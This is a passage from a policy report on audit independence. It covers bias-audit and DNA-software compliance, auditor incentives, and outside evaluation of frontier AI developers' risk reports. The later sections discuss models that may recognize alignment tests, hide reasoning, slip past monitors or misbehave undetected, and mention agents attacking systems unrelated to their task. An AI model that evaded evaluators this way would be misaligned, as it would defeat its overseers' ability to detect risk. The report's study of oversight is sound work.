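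An employer with no audit report on its website may have no automated tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also still be looking for an auditor, be keeping an unfavorable audit private, or have posted the report where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

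Null compliance hides policy-practice decoupling, because nobody can compare a rule with people's conduct without knowing whom the rule binds. The study's sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent after someone applies. But a better sample would not solve the main problem, which lies in the law.

The published audits may also be the more favorable ones. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio that low in 53% of audits, but the two results are closer than they seem because a full audit has 23 ratios. If nine in every 386 ratios were low at random, about four in ten full audits would contain at least one.

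Auditors gave a more direct reason for suspicion. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law. Wright and colleagues report that some of them said many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Such clients have a clear incentive not to publish, because a published ratio of 0.6 is evidence for anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day and applies only if the city notices.

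Groves and colleagues blame much of the trouble on definitions. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's scope until most companies considered their tools exempt. Interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The law never mentions the 0.8 threshold, but nine interviewees felt they had to address it to satisfy their clients, even though they considered it a flawed target. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

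The New York State Comptroller also found fault with the city's enforcement, calling it "ineffective" in a review of the two years to June 2025, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers. The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department relies on complaints to find violations, so a complaint that never reaches it probably goes uninvestigated.

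This is policy-practice decoupling at the regulator. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures and staff training. If it follows through, more employers may publish audits and fewer of the summaries may be defective. But enforcement can only make employers do the audit the law describes, and an employer could pass even a perfect inspection with an impact ratio that ignores the cutoff it actually uses.

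### A standard for DNA software

American courts increasingly hear evidence from software that interprets DNA mixtures, such as several people's DNA swabbed from a shoe. The software compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the mixture would be 1,000 times more probable if the suspect had contributed to it than if an unknown person had. A ratio below 1 means that the mixture would be more probable if the unknown person had contributed. The analyst must enter an estimate of how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio substantially.

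A forensic laboratory must test the software in a validation study before using it in criminal cases. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which sets requirements for these studies. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the studies as audits. An accountant would hesitate to call them that, because the laboratory is examining a tool it wants to use, and in some cases the software's developer seems to have done part of the work. But like audits, the studies are meant to give assurance to outsiders, in this case mainly judges.

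Jin and colleagues found five reports in a public repository, from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. All five concern STRmix, one of the two leading programs. For each requirement in ASB 018 that contained the word "shall", the researchers wrote down the most permissive reading. They then searched each report for a passage that could satisfy that reading and found one every time, so all five could count as compliant. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only the Maryland laboratory claimed in its report to follow it.

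Next they sorted passages from the standard and its factsheet into themes to work out what the standard's writers wanted at each of five stages of an audit. They did the same for the laboratories' reports, then went back to the standard to find the wording that let the reports diverge from those aims.

| Stage | What the standard aims for | What laboratories did | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
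| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst who runs it | Two entered the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate | Studies shall include "evaluating user input parameters", with no link to accuracy |
| Expectations | Decide in advance what performance is acceptable | Called results "high" or "expected" without giving a threshold | Laboratories must "address" accuracy, but need not write down a specification |
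| Measurement | Run enough tests on the kinds of sample found in real cases | Tested consistency between runs on one four-person sample in Maryland, and on eight mixtures in New York | "Sufficient" studies, with no definition |
| Judgment | State where the software should not be used | Set no limits by type of sample | "Limitations", undefined and with no duty to list them |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Left out details of the samples and exact results | "It is incumbent upon" laboratories, where binding clauses have "shall" |

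What a test leaves out matters a great deal. In one of the New York studies, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several of the software's misses occurred in such cases. A laboratory that enters the true number when testing the software removes this error from the test but not from its casework. When the New York laboratory found errors, it wrote that a trained analyst would notice and correct them, but it had not tested whether analysts do.

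The judgment stage shows most clearly how a study can be complete but useless. Maryland's laboratory found that the software wrongly pointed to non-contributors in up to 1.3% of tests and missed true contributors in up to 16%. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had never said what result would be unexpected, and a defense lawyer might well have set a different limit. New York's laboratory decided to treat likelihood ratios within a certain range as inconclusive, which gives defendants some protection against weak false matches, but not against strong ones on kinds of samples that the software handles badly.

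These findings depend on the researchers' reading of a short document. They inferred the standard's aims, since its writers had not listed them, and chose the most lenient reading of each requirement to find the widest possible gap. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly. Two of the researchers regularly testify as experts in cases involving such software. The repository held five reports, but the developer's figure of 91 American laboratories suggests that about a hundred exist, so the rest may be better or worse. Still, if a lenient reading fits the text, a laboratory could follow it and claim to comply.

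### From wording to audit washing

Compliance with ASB 018 and Local Law 144 becomes paperwork in similar ways. A laboratory can meet a requirement to "address" or "consider" a problem by writing one paragraph about it, and a checker can then confirm compliance only by looking for that paragraph. A requirement to measure how often wrong estimates lead to wrong results would have forced the laboratory to produce a number that might have been embarrassing.

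The organization being examined also chooses what the examination covers. A laboratory must test samples that represent the range it intends to analyze, but it doesn't have to state that range, so nobody can show that the samples don't represent it. New York employers decide whether the law covers their tools. Laboratories and employers can both avoid a difficult test without breaking a rule, and may not notice that they have done so.

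Undefined terms also let audits meet the rules without testing what matters. A laboratory that calls its tests "sufficient" can't be wrong if the word has no agreed meaning. Lam and colleagues hold that a criterion must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion on whether the client has met it, and that without standard practices, auditors may become liable for false assurance. Much of ASB 018 fails their requirement for criteria. The impact ratio mostly meets it, but a clear result can mislead readers at least as much as a vague one if it answers the wrong question.

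The damage comes when someone relies on the result. Judges weighing scientific evidence may consider whether standards govern a technique. In *United States v. Anderson*, a federal court found that a DNA program complied with the relevant standards, including the board's, and counted this in favor of admitting its results. A standard can thus lead to the audit washing that Goodman and Trehu warned of without anyone lying. The laboratory meets the requirements, its report correctly claims compliance, and the judge takes compliance to mean that the software is reliable for the sample in the case.

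Courts can also use the limits that a validation study sets. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory had validated. The missing limits in the five reports could therefore matter in a trial, because a defendant can't argue that a sample falls outside limits the laboratory never set.

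### From narrow tools to general models

Hiring tools and DNA software each do one narrow job, so any lesson they offer for audits of general AI models is an inference. They are easier to test in one respect, because a laboratory can mix DNA from known donors and compare the software's answer with the truth, and a hiring tool leaves a countable decision about each applicant. A general model has no fixed task, and the harms that people most want to rule out may never have happened. If experts left "sufficient" undefined when they could have agreed on a number of samples, people who write standards for general models will be more tempted to do the same. The European Union's code of practice already asks for "state-of-the-art" evaluations. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen warned of "vagueness and slippery terms" in the exchange between technical experts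 and policymakers.

Null compliance should be less of a problem for frontier AI, because there are few frontier developers and everybody knows who they are. A law can define its scope by a model's size or a company's revenue, rather than by how much weight a customer gives to a score. The 2026 state laws on frontier AI audits will be an early test of this approach. Frontier developers' reports also attract expert critics, sometimes within days, whereas Wright and colleagues doubted that ordinary job seekers could find or understand a bias audit. It should therefore be easier to catch a frontier developer ignoring a rule than to show that the rule is pointless.

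Two troubled regimes can't show how often audits go wrong. Christopher Hood objected that Power chose cases because they showed the effect, and that objection has some force here, since researchers are drawn to laws and standards that seem to be failing. The two regimes do show how a check can satisfy its rules and miss its aim, and the conditions that led to this (vague verbs, self-chosen scope and undefined terms) are present in frontier AI safety.

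Defenders of imperfect mandates reply that a weak audit law is better than none, because it builds skills and habits that a stronger law can use. Despite their findings, Wright and colleagues are sympathetic to this view. They think Local Law 144 is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure what their tools do, and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report based on the same interviews, concludes that the law failed overall but credits it with creating a standardized test. It also includes auditors' accounts of companies that adopted wider safeguards because of the law. One interviewee, who sold preparatory services to companies facing an audit and so had a financial interest in such laws, called this one "the first pancake", which is always bad but necessary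 for the rest.

The history of financial auditing supports the argument, since the rule on checking inventory improved after the McKesson & Robbins fraud. The audits published under Local Law 144 are weak, but they have also produced evidence that could help improve the law. Without them, Gerchick and colleagues could not have discovered the random scores, and the Comptroller would have had nothing to compare with the city's findings.

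Rules don't always get stronger over time. Lobbying narrowed New York's law before anyone had complied with it. The law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. ASB 018 advises laboratories to review their earlier studies and supplement them where necessary, yet none of the three laboratories with older studies in the repository had uploaded an updated one. Jin and colleagues suspect that a standard this compatible with existing practice may serve mainly to legitimize it. Such a standard gives laboratories that already comply no reason to build new skills.

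Starting with a weak mandate makes the most sense when outsiders can see the results and someone has the power to change the rule. New York's law partly met the first condition, but the results were scattered across web pages that took researchers hundreds of hours to find. Most DNA validation studies are not in the public repository, and a defendant's lawyers may be the first people outside the laboratory to examine one closely.

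## Who pays the auditor, grants access and controls publication

Some New York employers paid for a bias audit, disliked the result and kept it private. They could do this because the auditor worked for them and gave the report to them. In most audits, the organization being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee, controls much of what the auditor sees and can hire someone else the next year.

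### How dependence distorts a check

The client's choice of auditor can bias audit results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose some audit firms are stricter than others. A client that expects trouble asks around and hires a lenient one. No auditor has changed an opinion, but the published opinions are more favorable than the average firm's would have been. If enough clients do this, the strict firms lose business until they shrink or relax their standards.

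Once hired, an auditor has a financial reason to keep the client. If a client brings an audit firm $200,000 in profit a year and is likely to stay for ten years, refusing a clean opinion puts $2 million at risk. Signing a false one costs the firm money only if the problem comes to light. If the chance of that is 5%, and the damages and lost reputation would cost $20 million, the expected cost of signing is $1 million, so the firm is better off financially if it signs. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is $4 million, and the firm is better off refusing.

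Few auditors would consciously make this calculation. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such an auditor gives the client the benefit of the doubt and believes the judgment is fair.

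Control over access limits what even an impartial auditor can find. An evaluator working under a private contract may not be bound by a rule like the one that stops financial auditors from giving a clean opinion without enough evidence. The client's power to end the relationship strengthens its other powers, and the auditor can take it into account even if the client never uses or mentions it.

### Enron's two bills

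Enron, an energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. An internal email recorded a suggestion that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. In November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits for several years, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

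Consulting may have corrupted the audit, as people often argue from the two nearly equal sums, but Andersen would have had $25 million a year to lose even if it had never sold Enron any consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 dealt mainly with the consulting. It barred auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit, and it moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but the act did not do so. Companies still pay for their own audits. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so they tested one.

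### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

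The audit system had lasted more than ten years, although auditors, plants and the regulator all distrusted the audits and considered the system useless. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to act on and gave them only a formal review. Industry went to court to end the requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up, but lost.

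With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed about half of them, at random, under a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
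- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

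Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very low readings would. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. Readings under the new system were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, correcting 50% to 70% of the understatement.

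The plants also became cleaner. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and that the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

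The new system doesn't seem to have worked by attracting better auditors. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the researchers found that the same firm reported more honestly at plants that had not hired it than at plants that had.

Higher pay alone can't explain the change either. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Without checks, an auditor would have made the most money by taking the higher fee and inventing the numbers.

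The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that pay for accuracy helped separately in the second year. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when someone repeats the readings. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill.

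About three in ten plants submitted no audit, with or without the reform. Plants under both systems knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters harder on those days. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers caution that its results may not apply to other sectors or countries. Even so, it is much stronger evidence than a scandal such as Enron, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system.

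### What doesn't carry over to AI

The auditors in Gujarat could take accurate readings but often had reasons not to. An AI evaluator working in good faith can still miss a dangerous ability or fail to notice that the model has recognized the test, and better incentives would do little to prevent either mistake.

The repeat visits also relied on a measurement that two people could take in the same way. Some AI results can be checked like this, since a second team can rerun a hacking test and compare the scores. But evaluators have no agreed way to test whether a model would act against its developer, and a second team might well share the first team's blind spots.

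Pollution fell in Gujarat because a legal limit already existed and the regulator punished plants that far exceeded it. Without the threat of penalties, plants would have had little reason to clean up after an honest report. No legal limit applies to most of the claims that AI evaluators check.

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of similar plants, whereas a handful of frontier developers deal with a small group of evaluators with different specialties. Assigning these evaluators at random could send a biosecurity group to inspect a training process. A new evaluator also needs much longer than a day to understand a developer's internal systems.

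Other parts of the design would transfer more easily. Developers could pay into a common pool instead of paying evaluators directly, a second team could repeat part of the first team's work without warning, and contracts could stop a developer from dismissing an evaluator mid-assessment. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

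### Money, access and vetoes

Fees are less of a problem for some AI evaluators than they were for Andersen. METR, a nonprofit, relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Leicht describes another financial tie in an older essay, *The AI Eval Political Economy*. Many prominent evaluation groups share funders with the policy organizations that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can accuse the campaigners of trying to create work for their sister organizations.

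Leicht also describes a bias that accountants rarely face. A company doesn't want its auditor to find a hole in its accounts, but an AI developer can benefit from an alarming result, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking is also good at programming. Developers decide who gets access to a model and which findings to feature in its system card, so evaluators who want attention have reason to look for dramatic abilities instead of measuring how often a model misbehaves. He suggests that evaluation companies should be stricter commercial businesses and that governments or civil society groups should hire them, which would bring back the fee without the developer paying it.

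Control over access and publication makes auditors more dependent on companies than payment does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. A company could withdraw at any point and for any reason. It could also redact or anonymize non-public information about itself. METR disclosed this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report omits some supporting details without a note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval.

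Reviews of a single company may come with stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review and redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

A company's veto over publication affects what readers can learn even if the company never uses it. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, five favorable and five critical, and companies block four of the critical ones. The public sees five favorable reviews out of six and might conclude that 83% of assessments go well, when the real share is half. Readers who know that a veto exists but not how often companies use it can't correct for this. They can learn more from a critical review that is published, since the company could have blocked it.

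### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different arrangement, in which every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and he made outside access the first step because a promise to slow down is hard to verify from outside. He was worried about AI's growing part in building its successors and about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

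These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and asked governments to require it of others. According to Krywko, Amodei promised the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable.

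Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasized. Anthropic said it can't make all its safety evidence public because some of it would help malicious actors or commercial rivals, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

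One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part well, but Accenture is a harder case. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude, and an accounting firm with a joint business like that ordinarily could not audit its partner's books. Accenture is large enough that it hardly depends on Anthropic's money, but it sells services built on the product it evaluates.

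Under the approach to risk assessment that METR set out in a statement dated October 14, it may tell readers whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on redacted information. This improves on METR's practice in the spring, when details could be removed without readers being told. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon showed the limits of the new approach. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers know how much is missing but must rely on METR's account of what the redacted evidence shows.

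The table compares these terms with the Gujarat audits, by inference from the sources above.

| Who controls it | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | The plant | Chance | Anthropic |
| Payment | The plant | A central pool | Mostly METR's donors |
| Access | Three scheduled visits a year | Three scheduled visits a year | Ongoing, similar to an employee's |
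| Publication | Report goes to the regulator | Report goes to the regulator | METR publishes, Anthropic can redact |
| Repeat checks | Almost none | 20% of readings | None announced |
| Ending the arrangement | The plant can switch auditors | The plant cannot | Anthropic can |

Other developers have offered less, at least in public. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's essay. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while giving auditors far less access than a desk in the office would. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while, in his view, winning the race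 that its chief executive wants to slow. A damaging report during that period would be unusually expensive for the company.

### Capture and blindness

Critics of embedding think that evaluators will come to see the company as its staff do. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Both also distrusted the company's right to redact. Chiodo thought that a company which reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expected commercial and political considerations to decide what gets cut. Anthropic said it made redactions in METR's November assessment because the information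 could speed up other developers. Outsiders can't easily judge that reason, which could be both sound on safety grounds and commercially convenient.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

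Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike METR, those supervisors have legal powers and don't owe their position to the bank. Even so, their record is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its supervision, and he found its staff too deferential to banks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had stationed at Goldman Sachs, later said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding and fired her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed disputed her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

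The reply to the critics is that evaluators who keep their distance see very little. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from and called their own review relatively lightweight. Chiodo partly agrees. He told Krywko that auditors given a million documents get no more done than auditors given nothing, because they primarily need access to people. But talking to people every day also leads to the friendships he worries about.

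The reply seems right about frontier AI, where most of the important evidence is inside the company. An independent evaluator who can't see it is in a worse position than a slightly sympathetic one who can. But access isn't enough for sound work. Evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, as Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said according to EconoTimes. There is some hope about capture from the Gujarat experiment, where the same audit firms reported more honestly once plants could no longer choose them and someone else repeated their readings. Those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, however, so we can't learn much from the experiment about loyalties that build up over months in a shared office. An AI version might rotate the embedded staff and have a second team, based outside the company, redo part of their work.

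Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values outside evaluators but thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because the science of losing control of AI is young and companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. If so, evaluators offer expert opinions more than audit conclusions, and outsiders need the underlying evidence to challenge those opinions. Redacting most of that evidence is then a serious loss, even if the evaluators are independent.

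The current arrangement's main weakness is that it depends on Anthropic's consent. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that embedded evaluators be one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. A law could stop developers from dismissing evaluators, but much would still depend on who chooses them. In Gujarat, plant audits had been compulsory since 1996, but nearly three in ten still contained a false pass when the plants hired the auditors.

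## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's published risk reports in five rounds between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with the company's overall rating of the risk each time, but its opinion of the reasoning behind the rating varied far more. In May 2026 it wrote that a report did not adequately support its conclusion. The material METR saw and the material Anthropic could withhold from publication also changed from round to round.

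### October 2025: the pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report as practice for requirements that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose, along with one review by its own staff and one by METR.

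The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic listed nine ways a model could cause disaster, such as corrupting safety research or poisoning its successors' training data. The company made three claims that counted against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

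For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of the staff review, samples from its alignment tests and internal evidence about how autonomously Opus 4 could work. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, which METR's judgment would depend on. It followed up in writing and in interviews with questions such as how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

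Anthropic cut technical details from the public version of its report, citing misuse and commercial secrecy, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable, but recommended summarizing the evidence that had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. In response, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, but it did not include the estimate in the final report.

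METR graded 16 claims, nearly all on both the rigor of the analysis and the adequacy of the information. Of its 31 grades, 25 were "sufficient", six were "non-critical" and none was "critical". It agreed with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be capable of simple misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. This lowered METR's confidence only slightly, because Opus 4 had limited abilities. METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence would have changed the conclusion if that evidence had been different.

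An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic addressed many of them before publication, which reduced the counts to nine minor and three significant, including some new issues. The counts don't show whether Anthropic addressed the issues by finding new evidence or by rewriting sentences.

### March and May 2026: reviews of the original and the revision

In its next two rounds, METR published separate reviews of the report it first received and of Anthropic's revised version, and advised readers to rely on the review of the original. This reveals more than ordinary financial auditing, in which auditors usually ask managers to correct errors before signing their opinion, and investors see only the corrected accounts.

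In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had access to five passages withheld from the public, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR agreed, but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. Its main worry was that Opus 4.6 might have recognized when it was being tested for alignment. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

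METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is sound evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can't have this kind of evidence when it is deciding whether to release a model.

In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low for Opus 4.6 and anything less capable, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and unhelpfully framed questions, and it cited its own research on how badly people judge such matters. METR also noted that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it, and that Anthropic had left this out of its argument.

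METR also caught an error in Anthropic's summary of the survey, which counted one missing response as a "no". Such an error matters more in a small survey. If nine of ten people say no and one leaves the question blank, counting the blank as a no makes it look as if all ten said no.

METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. It accepted the rating because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research by itself in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them.

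Anthropic then drafted changes, and METR expected the public report to incorporate them. METR drew on nonpublic evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. In October 2025, Anthropic had asked METR to make this kind of judgment.

### October 2026: a low risk for the wrong reason

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, highlights the changes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters. METR's earlier reviews covered other dangers and gave no assurance about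 those filters.

Anthropic also had a Claude model review the misalignment section, which took 24 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review called the section largely faithful but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. An accountant would not accept a review by the product under examination as independent, but Anthropic could have left this one out if it had wanted only praise.

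Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the same section for METR in October, under the veto described earlier. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic's comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

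METR's reason for agreeing matters because capabilities change. This report infers that, in terms of the audit risk formula, METR was relying on low inherent risk rather than strong controls. If there is a 1% chance that a model is both able and inclined to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards would stop half of such cases, the remaining risk is 0.5%. If a more capable successor raises that chance to 20% and the safeguards stay the same, the remaining risk is 10%. A reader who remembers only that METR agreed would not know that the risk could rise this way.

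Anthropic's argument also leaves room for doubt because its supporting claims may not be independent. Its claim that the models were "very unlikely" to have severe, general misalignment that nobody had noticed rested on four weaker claims, each worded as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a badly misaligned model would pass each of four checks 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, it would pass all four less than 1% of the time. If they share a blind spot, it could pass all four almost 30% of the time. A model that recognizes when it is being tested might create such a blind spot.

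In its review, METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have found this out without a reviewer who had seen more.

### November 2026: more access, less in print

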